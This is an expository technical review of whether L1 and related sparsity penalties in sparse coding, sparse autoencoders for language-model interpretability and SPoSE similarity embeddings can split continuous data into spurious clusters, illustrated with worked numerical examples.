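# Whether sparse regularisation creates spurious clusters in learned representations

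## Sparse codes, sparse autoencoders and what counts as a spurious cluster

Sparse coding methods describe each item in a data set (an image patch, say, or the internal state of a neural network) as a sum of a few building blocks from a large set. Most of these methods use regularisation, adding a penalty to the fit that grows as a description uses more building blocks, or uses them more heavily, so that most entries in the description end up at zero. The resulting descriptions often fall into groups. These groups may reflect structure in the data or, where the data come from inside a language model, how the model arranges what it has learned. But a penalty that turns small numbers into zeros can also break up a smooth spread of data, so the groups may come from the penalty alone. Few studies test this directly. The evidence consists of derivations, experiments on synthetic data with a known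 answer, and measurements on trained networks, and a result of one kind does not necessarily carry over to another.

### The sparse coding objective

Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, set out the standard form of the problem. An input x is a list of m numbers. A dictionary D is a set of p directions in the same m-dimensional space, and each of those directions is an atom. The task is to find the code α, one coefficient per atom, that minimises

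½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

Here Dα is the reconstruction, the sum of the atoms weighted by their coefficients. The first term is half the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients multiplied by a constant λ, which controls how strongly the use of atoms is penalised. The atoms with non-zero coefficients make up the input's support, and their number is L0.

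A small example has inputs with two coordinates and three atoms of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6). The input (4, 3) can be rebuilt exactly by the code (4, 3, 0), which uses d₁ and d₂, or by the code (0, 0, 5), which uses only d₃. With λ = 0.5, the error plus penalty is 3.5 for the two-atom code and 2.5 for the one-atom code. Neither is the minimum, because cutting the single coefficient from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.125 of error but reduces the penalty by 0.25, for a total of 2.375. This shrinkage is soft thresholding, the same operation that produces the exact zeros. Mairal and colleagues prove a test for whether a code is optimal, based on the inner product of each atom with the remainder (the input minus the reconstruction). This inner product must equal λ in size for atoms in use and must not exceed λ in size for the others. The remainder here is (0.4, 0.3), which gives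 0.5 for d₃, 0.4 for d₁ and 0.3 for d₂. The optimal code is therefore (0, 0, 4.5), its support is d₃, and its L0 is 1.

Penalising L0 directly would favour codes with few atoms, but finding the best small subset of atoms is NP-hard for general dictionaries, so no known algorithm does it efficiently. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) describes the L1 norm as the usual convex substitute, which gives the same solution as L0 under suitable conditions on the dictionary. Those conditions mostly require that the atoms have little correlation with each other, and Mairal and colleagues point out that dictionaries learned from data do not meet them. They conclude that a code may not be unique and advise caution in using a code to represent its input. In the extreme case where two atoms coincide, any split of a coefficient between them leaves the objective unchanged. When atoms are merely similar,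 two nearly identical inputs can end up with different supports, which matters a good deal if inputs are then sorted by support. Raising λ usually produces more zeros, but in a few cases it produces fewer.

In most applications the dictionary is also unknown, and the method learns the atoms and codes together by minimising the same cost summed over all inputs. The atoms need a cap on their length. Without one, replacing d₃ with (8, 6) would let a coefficient of 0.5 make the same contribution as a coefficient of 5 did before, with a tenth of the penalty. The joint problem is not convex, so an algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best dictionary.

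### Why researchers penalise non-zero values

The idea of learning the dictionary came from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field conjectured that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough to represent any given natural image. Principal components analysis, the standard method at the time, finds the directions of greatest variance, and on image patches it gave patterns that spread over the whole patch. Cells in the primary visual cortex instead respond to short edges at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field trained 192 atoms on 16 × 16 pixel patches from photographs of the American northwest, and the great majority came out as small oriented edges. They reported qualitatively similar results with three penalties, including the absolute value (the L1 penalty) and log(1 + x²), which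 they used for their main figure.

Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images made from known sparse components, and it recovered the components. This is good evidence about sparse data, but it doesn't show what the method returns when the data aren't sparse. The coefficients' kurtosis, a measure of how sharply a distribution peaks and how heavy its tails are, bears on that question. It was 20 for trained atoms and already 7.0 for random, untrained ones. Olshausen and Field attributed the positive kurtosis for the untrained atoms to the sparsification itself. So part of a code's apparent sparsity comes from the penalty, even before the dictionary has learned anything about images.

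In their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Interpretability researchers adopted this overcomplete case.

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and that the concept's strength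 is how far an activation vector extends in that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists this hypothesis among the field's core hypotheses.

If both ideas are right, recovering the concepts means recovering a long list of strengths from a shorter activation vector. Many long lists fit the same short vector, so this is impossible in general. It becomes possible if almost all the strengths are zero, which is why the penalty matters so much. We expect zeros because a single sentence touches on very few concepts, even though a whole corpus may touch on a vast number. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume that every activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown "network features", and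 they aim to find a dictionary with a close match for each feature. But minimising the loss produces a sparse code even if this assumption is false.

### The sparse autoencoder and its variants

Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation for every input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that with a single pass through a small network:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

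The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix, adds constants (the biases b), and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds x from the code f. Each hidden unit is an SAE feature, and its column of W_dec is its decoder direction, so the columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, averaged over a large set of activations. Because this objective omits the ½ in the sparse coding objective, λ = 1 here gives the same balance between reconstruction error and sparsity as λ = 0.5 there.

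Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs of this kind to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They chose the method partly because it can handle that much data. They also worried that classical dictionary learning might be "too strong" and recover structure from the activations that the network itself cannot access.

The drawback of a single pass is that the atoms no longer compete for the input inside the encoder. Take the three atoms from before as both encoder and decoder weights, with all biases at zero. For the input (4, 3), the encoder gives 4, 3 and 5. The ReLU leaves all three values unchanged, so the reconstruction is (8, 6), twice the input. An L1-trained SAE has to learn weights and biases that avoid this.

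TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by dropping the L1 penalty and zeroing all but the k largest activations, as a primer in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains. With k = 1, the code in the example becomes (0, 0, 5), which reconstructs the input perfectly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to the whole batch, the set of inputs that training processes together, so that complex inputs can have more features and simple ones fewer. Suppose the batch holds (4, 3) and (2, 0), and the encoder gives (4, 3, 5) for the first and (2, 0, 1.6) for the second. With k = 1, TopK keeps the 5 and the 2. BatchTopK keeps the two largest values overall, 5 and 4, so the first input gets two features and the second gets none. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, as in the formulas of *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), so an input's code no longer depends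 on the other inputs in the batch. JumpReLU SAEs use thresholds during training as well, and learn them there. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero.

A result about the L1 penalty therefore needs a separate argument before it applies to the other variants, which do not shrink the values they keep. The families also overlap. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), a TopK limit is equivalent to a penalty whose strength varies by input, and a BatchTopK limit is equivalent to a penalty with the same strength across the batch. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds sparsity penalties to TopK SAEs, applying them to the activations before the selection step.

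### Inputs, directions and features that fire together

Researchers can cluster different kinds of objects in the output of an SAE, and published claims do not always concern the same kind.

Inputs can cluster by their codes. An input's code is a point in a space with one coordinate per feature, and inputs with similar codes lie close together. In sparse coding with a fixed dictionary, the penalty can affect only these codes, because the atoms don't change.

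Decoder directions can cluster as well, though the sparsity penalty affects them only indirectly, through training. They are vectors in the network's activation space, and their closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the toy dictionary, d₁ and d₃ have a similarity of 0.8, while d₁ and d₂ have a similarity of 0. Bricken and colleagues mapped 4,096 features from one SAE and 512 from another onto a plane using UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours close when it flattens a high-dimensional space.

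Features can also form a group by firing together. If two features are each active on 100 out of 10,000 words, they would coincide on about one word by chance. If they coincide on 80, they belong together in some sense, regardless of their directions.

Grouping features by direction can give different clusters from grouping them by how often they fire together. In a TopK SAE with k = 1, only one feature can fire at a time, so even features with very similar directions never fire together. In an SAE that allows several active features, two features at right angles can fire on exactly the same words. Training can also separate features whose concepts occur together in the text. This happens in absorption, where a specific feature takes over the direction of a general one that always accompanies it, and the two stop firing together.

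### Spurious with respect to what?

A cluster here is a group of items that are more densely packed or more alike than a continuous, single-peaked distribution would produce. It is spurious if it appears in a method's output but is absent from the thing the method is said to describe. Whether a cluster is spurious therefore depends on the claim being made, and people use SAEs to make different claims. Peng and colleagues discuss SAEs as a tool for social science, where the features describe a collection of texts and are used to find what predicts a congressional speaker's party or clicks on a headline. The network is just an instrument for that purpose. Others want to know how the network itself works. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

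An SAE trained on a language model's activations for weather reports might produce codes that fall into two groups, one for cold days and one for hot days. This finding can be wrong in three ways.

The groups may not exist in the data. If the temperatures in the reports spread smoothly around a single peak, the days don't fall into two kinds, and the penalty or the threshold created the division. Olshausen and Field noticed a similar problem in principal components analysis. Noise with the same amplitude spectrum as natural images gives leading components that look identical to those of the images, so the oriented appearance of these components is not evidence that they reflect oriented edges in the photographs.

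The groups may also be present in the data without the network having learned them. Suppose the reports come from a cold country and a hot one, with different place names and vocabulary. The split is then real, and a social scientist could report it. But even in a network with random weights, activations retain some information about the input words, so an SAE can find the split although training has taught the network nothing about climate. A feature's effects on the network's later computation provide separate evidence. Bricken and colleagues did not use these effects to train their SAE, so the effects could serve as a check.

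The network may also have learned the structure correctly, while the dictionary gives it the wrong geometry. For example, the network might represent temperature as a smooth curve. If the SAE covers that curve with several features, each active on one stretch (tiling), a map of the features shows separate clusters. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, derive the shape that each architecture can impose. A feature in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. A feature in a TopK SAE responds to a wedge-shaped region, because it is active only when its activation is among the k largest. On two-dimensional synthetic data, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did badly on a concept that no flat boundary could separate from the rest.

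Good reconstruction does not rule out such distortion. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and, in the more realistic version, very unequal frequencies. All four architectures they trained explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a nested design) recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent, while TopK recovered 43%. A map of decoder directions from one of those three SAEs would mostly show directions that the data do not contain. It is less certain that SAEs do as badly on real language models, because the synthetic directions were random and independent, and nobody has a list of a real network's true directions to check against.

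Splitting a continuous concept into pieces can be an error about the data or about geometry, depending on the claim. Someone who concludes that the weather reports come in two kinds is wrong about the data, which contain no such groups. Someone might instead conclude that the network stores cold and hot as separate categories when it stores temperature as a curve. This is an error about geometry, because the network did learn about temperature but the dictionary misrepresents the shape of what it learned.

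## How an L1 penalty sorts continuous data into groups

An L1 penalty can split a continuous concept into groups without a neural network or any training. Two fixed atoms and a set of evenly spread points are enough, and the groups can be calculated from a short formula for the optimal code.

### Soft thresholding and its flat boundaries

Suppose the atoms have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other (orthonormal atoms), and the coefficients z_i cannot be negative, as in an SAE. Write y_i = x·d_i for the inner product of the input with atom i, which measures how far the input extends along that atom. With such atoms, the squared reconstruction error is the sum of (y_i − z_i)² over all atoms, plus a constant for any part of the input that the atoms can't reach. The objective therefore splits into a separate problem for each atom:

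minimise ½(y_i − z_i)² + λz_i, with z_i ≥ 0

The slope of this cost is z_i − y_i + λ, which is zero at z_i = y_i − λ. If y_i is smaller than λ, that point is negative and so off limits. The cost then rises all the way from zero, and the best coefficient is zero itself. Both cases fit in one line:

z_i = max(0, x·d_i − λ)

This formula is soft thresholding for non-negative codes, and *Positive Competitive Networks for Sparse Reconstruction* (2023) gives the same coordinate-by-coordinate proof. An SAE encoder with weights d_i and bias −λ computes exactly this function. When the atoms overlap, the formula no longer gives the minimum and is only the first step of an iterative algorithm for non-negative sparse coding, as *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) shows. For the input (4, 3) and the three atoms of the earlier example, with λ = 0.5, the formula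 gives (3.5, 2.5, 4.5), while the optimal code is (0, 0, 4.5).

With orthonormal atoms, atom i belongs to the support exactly when x·d_i is greater than λ. The inputs with x·d_i = λ form a flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) perpendicular to the atom, at distance λ from the origin. These surfaces divide the input space into regions, and all inputs in a region have the same support. With p atoms there are up to 2^p regions, so 20 atoms allow more than a million.

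The formula for each boundary's position contains only its atom and λ, not the density of the data, so a boundary can pass through the densest part of the data or through an empty gap.

Flat boundaries also arise when the atoms aren't orthonormal. Tibshirani and Taylor (2011), in *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems*, study the L1 problem with an arbitrary fixed dictionary, which statisticians call the lasso. They prove that almost every input has a neighbourhood in which the support and signs of the coefficients stay the same. The support changes only at boundaries made of finitely many flat pieces. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, derive a similar result for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. Each of these SAEs divides the input space into convex regions with flat sides, and within each region the whole SAE is a single linear map plus a constant. Neither result shows whether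 real data avoid the boundaries or cross them.

### Points on a quarter circle

Suppose the data points are spread evenly along the quarter of the unit circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so they form no groups, and the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ), and its code is (max(0, cos θ − λ), max(0, sin θ − λ)). For example, the point at 30° is (0.866, 0.5), and its code is (0.566, 0.2) for λ = 0.3 and (0.166, 0) for λ = 0.7.

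Both atoms are active when cos θ and sin θ both exceed λ, which happens when θ is between arcsin λ and 90° − arcsin λ. The share of points in that range is 1 − 2 arcsin(λ)/90°. For λ = 0.3, the lower angle is 17.46°, so the share is 1 − 34.92/90, or 61%. The lower angle is 30° for λ = 0.5 and 44.43° for λ = 0.7.

| λ | First atom only | Both atoms | Second atom only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
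| 0.3 | 19.4% | 61.2% | 19.4% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 49.4% | 1.3% | 49.4% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 41.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Once λ passes 0.707, the points in the middle of the arc get an all-zero code, which leaves a gap between the two sides.

At λ = 0.7, cosine similarity makes the codes look as if there were a gap between two groups, although a few codes still connect them. Two codes that use only the first atom have the form (a, 0) and (b, 0), so their similarity is exactly 1 whatever a and b are. Codes that use different single atoms have a similarity of exactly 0. Since 98.7% of the points use a single atom, about 97.5% of all pairs have a similarity of exactly 1 or exactly 0, whereas the similarities between the original points covered the whole range in between. Points at 0° and 44° have a similarity of 0.72 as inputs and 1 as codes. Points at 44.4° and 45.6°,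 1.2° apart, have a similarity of 0.9998 as inputs and 0 as codes. The codes that connect the groups come from a band 1.15° wide, so a sample of 100 points would contain about one of them.

In Euclidean distance, however, the codes for 44.4° and 45.6° are slightly closer together than the inputs. The codes, (0.0145, 0) and (0, 0.0145), lie 0.0205 apart, and the inputs lie 0.0209 apart. Tibshirani and Taylor prove that a lasso reconstruction never moves further than the input does. With orthonormal atoms, the distance between two codes equals the distance between their reconstructions, so codes never lie further apart than their inputs. The codes of the quarter circle form an unbroken L, which runs from (0.3, 0) almost to the origin, turns a tiny corner and continues to (0, 0.3).

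The codes are still no longer evenly spread. Near 0°, a step along the circle hardly changes the cosine, so codes pile up at the far end of each arm. Of the codes that use only the first atom, 58% have a coefficient above 0.2 and 17% have one below 0.1. Clustering by Euclidean distance would therefore find two dense ends and a thin middle, which is a milder artefact than two isolated groups.

Shrinkage keeps neighbouring inputs together here, and many methods remove it. One method, which Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016) call debiasing in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, keeps the support that L1 found and refits the coefficients by least squares. After refitting, the codes for 44.4° and 45.6° are (0.714, 0) and (0, 0.714), about 1.01 apart, although the inputs are only 0.02 apart. A TopK code with k = 1 makes the same jump at 45°. Budd and colleagues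 note that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs are discontinuous at the boundaries of their regions, while ReLU SAEs are not. So variants that remove shrinkage, the best-known defect of the L1 penalty, can separate neighbours under either measure of distance.

The groups don't depend on a bad reconstruction. λ = 0.7 is too high for practical use, since it reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.3, 0) and loses about two thirds of the squared length of the inputs on average. But the TopK code with k = 1 loses only 18% and produces the same two groups.

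The support also depends on the input's length, because the penalty λ does not scale with the input. At λ = 0.7, an input at 45° with length 10 is (7.07, 7.07) and keeps both atoms. A shorter input in almost the same direction may keep one atom or none. When inputs differ in length, some may therefore fall into a group of "pure" codes partly because they are short.

Researchers in image recognition ran into a version of this problem, in which similar inputs get different sparse codes. *A Two-Layer Local Constrained Sparse Coding Method for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2015) shows two similar-looking image patches that share only two of their five atoms, though a greedy search chose those atoms without an L1 penalty. Mairal and colleagues review several methods that address this instability. Laplacian sparse coding, for instance, adds a term to the objective that encourages similar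 inputs to have similar codes, which ordinary sparse coding does not reliably ensure.

### The limit of one atom per input

At λ = 0.7, the code records little more than which atom is nearer. This is close to k-means, a clustering algorithm used to find k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.

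*Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) describes this problem as an extreme case of dictionary learning, in which every input uses one atom and the coefficient is always 1. Each input is then reconstructed as its atom, so the squared reconstruction error is the k-means objective. If the coefficient is free, inputs group by direction, regardless of length. Every input on the quarter circle has length 1, so freeing the coefficient doesn't change the assignments.

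Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein introduced K-SVD, a widely used dictionary learning algorithm, as a generalisation of k-means, according to *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013). K-SVD alternates between finding a sparse code for each input with the dictionary fixed and updating each atom to fit what the other atoms leave unexplained in the inputs that use it. If each input uses only one atom, with its coefficient fixed at 1, these become the two steps of k-means.

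Budd and colleagues show that an SAE's training loss becomes the k-means objective if the encoder gives a constant output within each region of input space. A real SAE is more flexible, because its coefficients can vary within a region and regions can share atoms. They also show that the regions of a TopK SAE are the cells of a power diagram, a nearest-centre partition in which each centre has a weight that enlarges or shrinks its cell. With k = 1, encoder rows of equal length and no bias, the weights are equal and every input goes to its nearest centre, as in k-means.

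K-means divides any cloud of points, because adding centres reduces the error whether or not the data have groups. On the quarter circle, the mean squared error is 0.189 with one centre. It falls by 73% to 0.050 with two centres, placed at the means of the two halves, then to 0.023 with three and 0.013 with four. The boundary between the two centres lies at 45°, where nothing in the data changes. The best split of a one-dimensional bell curve into two groups goes through the peak, where the data are densest, and still removes 64% of the variance.

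Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, tested k-means on simulated data with 2,000 observations and six variables. When the data came from a single-peaked Gaussian with correlated variables, k-means cut the elongated cloud into the same two halves from different random starts, which shows that a perfectly reproducible partition can still be spurious. The adjusted Rand index, a score of agreement between two groupings, was 1.00 for ordinary k-means and 0.999 for a version based on cosine similarity. The silhouette, which measures how well groups are separated and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.26 for ordinary k-means, compared with 0.82 on data with five real groups. The cosine version scored 0.46 on the same structureless cloud, making it look better separated, as it does on the quarter circle.

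Some clustering algorithms can return a single group. The one described in *Data clustering using a model granular magnet* kept almost all of 1,000 points from a round Gaussian cloud together.

A penalty can also be designed to favour groups. Huml, Tasissa and Ba (2024), in *Clustering Inductive Biases with Unrolled Networks*, multiply each coefficient's penalty by the squared distance between the input and that coefficient's atom, and require the coefficients to sum to 1. If the atoms didn't also have to reproduce the input, the code with the lowest penalty would put all its weight on the nearest atom, which is k-means again. A two-dimensional map of their codes for handwritten digits shows groups, but the images already come from ten digits, so we can't tell from the map how much of the grouping the penalty added.

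### When sparse coding recovers what is there

Sparse coding has strong guarantees when each input really is a sum of a few atoms from a known dictionary. The simplest guarantee uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. As Papyan and colleagues summarise it, if the true code has fewer than

½(1 + 1/μ)

non-zero entries, then no other code is as sparse, and minimising the L1 norm among all codes that rebuild the input exactly will find it. With μ = 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five active atoms. In the earlier three-atom dictionary μ is 0.8, the bound is 1.125, and the guarantee covers only one. If d₁ and d₂ really produced the input (4, 3) there, sparse coding would return d₃ instead.

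*Quantum Sparse Recovery and Quantum Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) notes that no weaker bound on coherence would work for every dictionary. For example, three atoms in a plane at 120° to each other have a coherence μ of 0.5, so the guarantee covers one active atom. It fails with two because d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃, so the same vector can be written with a single atom. SAE codes avoid this particular ambiguity because their coefficients can't be negative.

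For most dictionaries, though, the bound is too strict, because the pair of atoms that overlaps most determines μ on its own. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves a less strict condition that adds up each atom's overlaps with several others. If one pair of atoms has an inner product of 0.4 and all other pairs are at right angles, the simple bound allows only one active atom, while the less strict condition allows any number. *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by L1 minimization* (2011) also calls the limits from mutual coherence overly pessimistic.

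The simple guarantee covers only a few active features in dictionaries as large as those of SAEs, because coherence can't be arbitrarily small when atoms outnumber dimensions. *Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* (2014) gives its lower limit as the square root of (N − P)/(P(N − 1)) for N atoms in P dimensions. Any dictionary as large as the biggest one that Bricken and colleagues trained (131,072 features for 512 neurons) therefore has a coherence of at least 0.044, so the guarantee covers at most 11 active features. For the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, which had 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, it covers at most five, but about 20 directions were active at a time.

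Recovery may still be possible under a different condition, which uses the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest set of linearly dependent atoms. If the spark is greater than 2k, an input has at most one code with k or fewer active atoms. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, so when the true directions are known, codes with up to 50 active atoms are unique. The poor recovery in that experiment must therefore come from learning the dictionary, or from an encoder that fails to find the unique code.

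*Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the spark condition to the inside of trained classifiers. Under its assumptions, the learned representation preserves the condition, so the underlying variables have a unique sparse solution. The paper suggests that this may explain why SAEs work in practice. But a unique solution helps only if the encoder can find it. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a standard SAE encoder probably can't, because it is too simple for the usual sparse coding solutions. The paper adds that researchers don't understand well whether SAE dictionaries meet the conditions for unique codes.

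One-pass encoders also have a guarantee, but a weaker one. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) considers an encoder that takes the inner product of the input with every atom and keeps the k largest. The encoder is guaranteed to find the right atoms if kμ is at most half the ratio of the smallest true coefficient to the largest. With a coherence μ of 0.1 and two active atoms, the guarantee requires the smaller coefficient to be at least 40% of the larger. With five active atoms, it requires all the coefficients to be equal. Exact L1 minimisation finds the right five atoms at that coherence whatever the sizes of their coefficients.

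When the dictionary is unknown as well, the guarantees become local. *Sparse and spurious* (2014) proves that the L1 objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary if the atoms overlap little, the codes are sparse, the noise is low and λ is set suitably. Training may still end in another minimum. The most favourable case has one active atom per input. *Local identifiability of l₁-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) shows that, in its example where all atoms overlap equally, the true dictionary is then always locally recoverable if the overlap μ is below 1. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a related result, that SAEs can fully recover the true features as the data approach one active feature per input. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also requires that different features rarely occur together.

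Using one atom per input is the best case for recovery if each input really contains only one atom, but otherwise it makes the code behave most like k-means.

### What decides between the two cases

Low coherence alone does not prevent spurious groups. The two atoms of the quarter circle have a coherence of zero, the lowest possible value, and every point on the arc has an exact code, (cos θ, sin θ). The groups appear because many of those coefficients are smaller than λ. With orthonormal atoms and no noise, soft thresholding recovers the right support if and only if every non-zero coefficient exceeds λ. If noise changes each inner product by up to 0.1 and the smallest true non-zero coefficient is 0.5, any λ between 0.1 and 0.4 still recovers the right support.

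For groups in the supports to correspond to real differences in which atoms the inputs use, each coefficient must be either close to zero or clearly larger than λ, so that few inputs lie near a boundary between supports. If the coefficients run continuously from zero past λ, the boundary passes through a region that contains inputs.

A small λ with overlapping atoms largely avoids the cut. If the quarter circle has a third atom at 45° and λ approaches zero, each point uses the two atoms on either side of it, and the weight passes gradually from one to the next. The cosine similarity between the codes for 44.4° and 45.6° rises from 0 to 0.9998 because both now rely almost entirely on the new atom. A high penalty still creates groups despite the overlap. At λ = 0.7, only a quarter of the points use two of the three atoms, and the rest fall into three single-atom groups.

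An overlapping dictionary can remove the jumps between the codes of neighbouring inputs and still leave those codes far apart. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (Luther and Seung, 2022) shows that when two overlapping atoms d₁ and d₂ are active, a small change of the input along their difference changes the code by 1/√(1 − d₁·d₂) times as much. This factor is 1.85 for atoms 45° apart and about 7 for atoms with an inner product of 0.98. Luther and Seung also tested a dictionary of 784 atoms trained on handwritten digits. The codes were more sensitive to a slight warping of a digit than to a change of the same size towards a different image, and a nearest-neighbour classifier did worse on the codes than on the raw pixels.

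Sparsity may also come from the data. Bakaraju and Konda (2019) argue in *Only Sparsity Based Loss Function for Learning Representations* that networks develop sparse codes because their inputs lie on a strongly curved or broken surface, with different hidden units covering different parts of it. In their toy experiment, they divided a sphere into patches, gave the patches random class labels, and trained a network to predict the labels. Sparsity increased with the number of patches. But the points covered the sphere, so the breaks were in the labels rather than the inputs. The result therefore supports a link between sparsity and discontinuous tasks more than one between sparsity and clustered inputs.

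Sparse codes computed at a single penalty often can't show whether groups come from the data or from the penalty. For example, the quarter circle can be compared with a second data set whose points all lie on the two axes, between 0.71 and 1 from the origin. At λ = 0.7 both data sets give codes in almost exactly the same places, although only the second has groups. At λ = 0.1, 87% of the quarter-circle points use both atoms, while every point in the second data set still uses only one. This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty only because the atoms stay fixed. Retraining an SAE with a smaller penalty also changes its dictionary, so a group that disappears may have depended on the old atoms and not on the threshold.

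## How L1 merges dimensions in embeddings learned from similarity judgements

In the quarter-circle example, the atoms were fixed, so the penalty could change only the codes. When a method also learns its dimensions from the data, the penalty affects how many dimensions there are and what each one represents. Embeddings of everyday objects are a useful case because the best-known method for learning them comes with an explicit argument for why L1 merges dimensions, and psychologists have independent lists of categories to compare the results with.

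### Fitting an embedding to odd-one-out choices

Zheng, Baker and colleagues introduced the method, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019). They showed online workers photographs of three objects and asked which one was least similar to the other two. This is the same as choosing the most similar pair, with the third object as context. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but not if it is wine. The data covered 1,854 kinds of object and 1.45 million triplets, about 0.13% of all possible triplets.

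SPoSE gives each object i a vector x_i with no negative values. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors, and a softmax turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities:

P(i and j chosen) = exp(x_i·x_j) / [exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k)]

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and tools, and an apple is (2, 0), a banana (1.5, 0) and a hammer (0, 2). The apple and banana have a similarity of 3 and the other pairs have a similarity of 0, so the model predicts that people will pair the fruit 91% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the vectors that minimise

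−Σ log P(pair chosen in triplet t) + λ Σ ‖x_i‖₁, with all values non-negative

The first sum runs over triplets and the second over objects. Unlike sparse coding, SPoSE has no separate dictionary, and it fits each object's vector against those of the other objects.

Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and chose the λ that gave the best predictions on a held-out tenth of the triplets. They discarded the many dimensions that shrank almost to zero, which left 49. A typical object used 14 of these. The embedding predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets. No model could exceed about 67.3%, because people disagree with each other.

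### Why similar dimensions merge

Suppose two dimensions are identical, with each object i having the value x_i in both. Together they add 2x_i x_j to the similarity of objects i and j. A single dimension with values √2·x_i adds the same amount, so merging them leaves the predictions unchanged. But it reduces the L1 penalty for object i by 29%, from 2x_i to 1.41x_i. A squared L2 penalty, the sum of the squared values, is 2x_i² in both cases and so does not favour merging.

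Zheng and colleagues extend the argument to dimensions that are similar but not identical. An object with values a and b on two such dimensions gets the merged value (a + b)/√2. Merging still reduces the L1 penalty by 29%, but it now changes the similarity of objects i and j by −½(a_i − b_i)(a_j − b_j). The two dimensions merge if the reduction in the penalty outweighs the loss of fit.

For example, suppose an apple and a banana both have the values (1, 0.6) on a fruit dimension and a vegetable dimension, and a carrot has (0.6, 1). The two fruits have a similarity of 1.36, and each has a similarity of 1.2 to the carrot. After the dimensions merge, all three objects have the value 1.13 on the combined dimension, and every pair has a similarity of 1.28. The predicted chance that people pair the fruits falls from 37% to 33%. Merging reduces the L1 penalty by 29% and worsens the fit only slightly,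 so a real but weak distinction can disappear.

Merging identical dimensions is a special case of rotation. Objects with equal values on two dimensions lie on a diagonal, and merging turns the diagonal into an axis. The choice model uses only dot products, which rotation preserves. Rotation also leaves a squared L2 penalty unchanged, because that penalty depends only on vector lengths. L1 depends on the axes, so it can select one set of dimensions from several that predict exactly the same choices. Non-negativity rules out rotations that would make values negative.

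The clusters someone finds therefore depend on how they group the objects. An exact merger cannot create clusters based on cosine similarity, because it leaves every similarity unchanged. But if they group objects by their largest dimension, merging the fruit and vegetable dimensions turns two groups into one, even if no object has moved relative to any other. If objects vary smoothly between two dimensions that stay separate, grouping by largest dimension splits them into two groups where the two values are equal.

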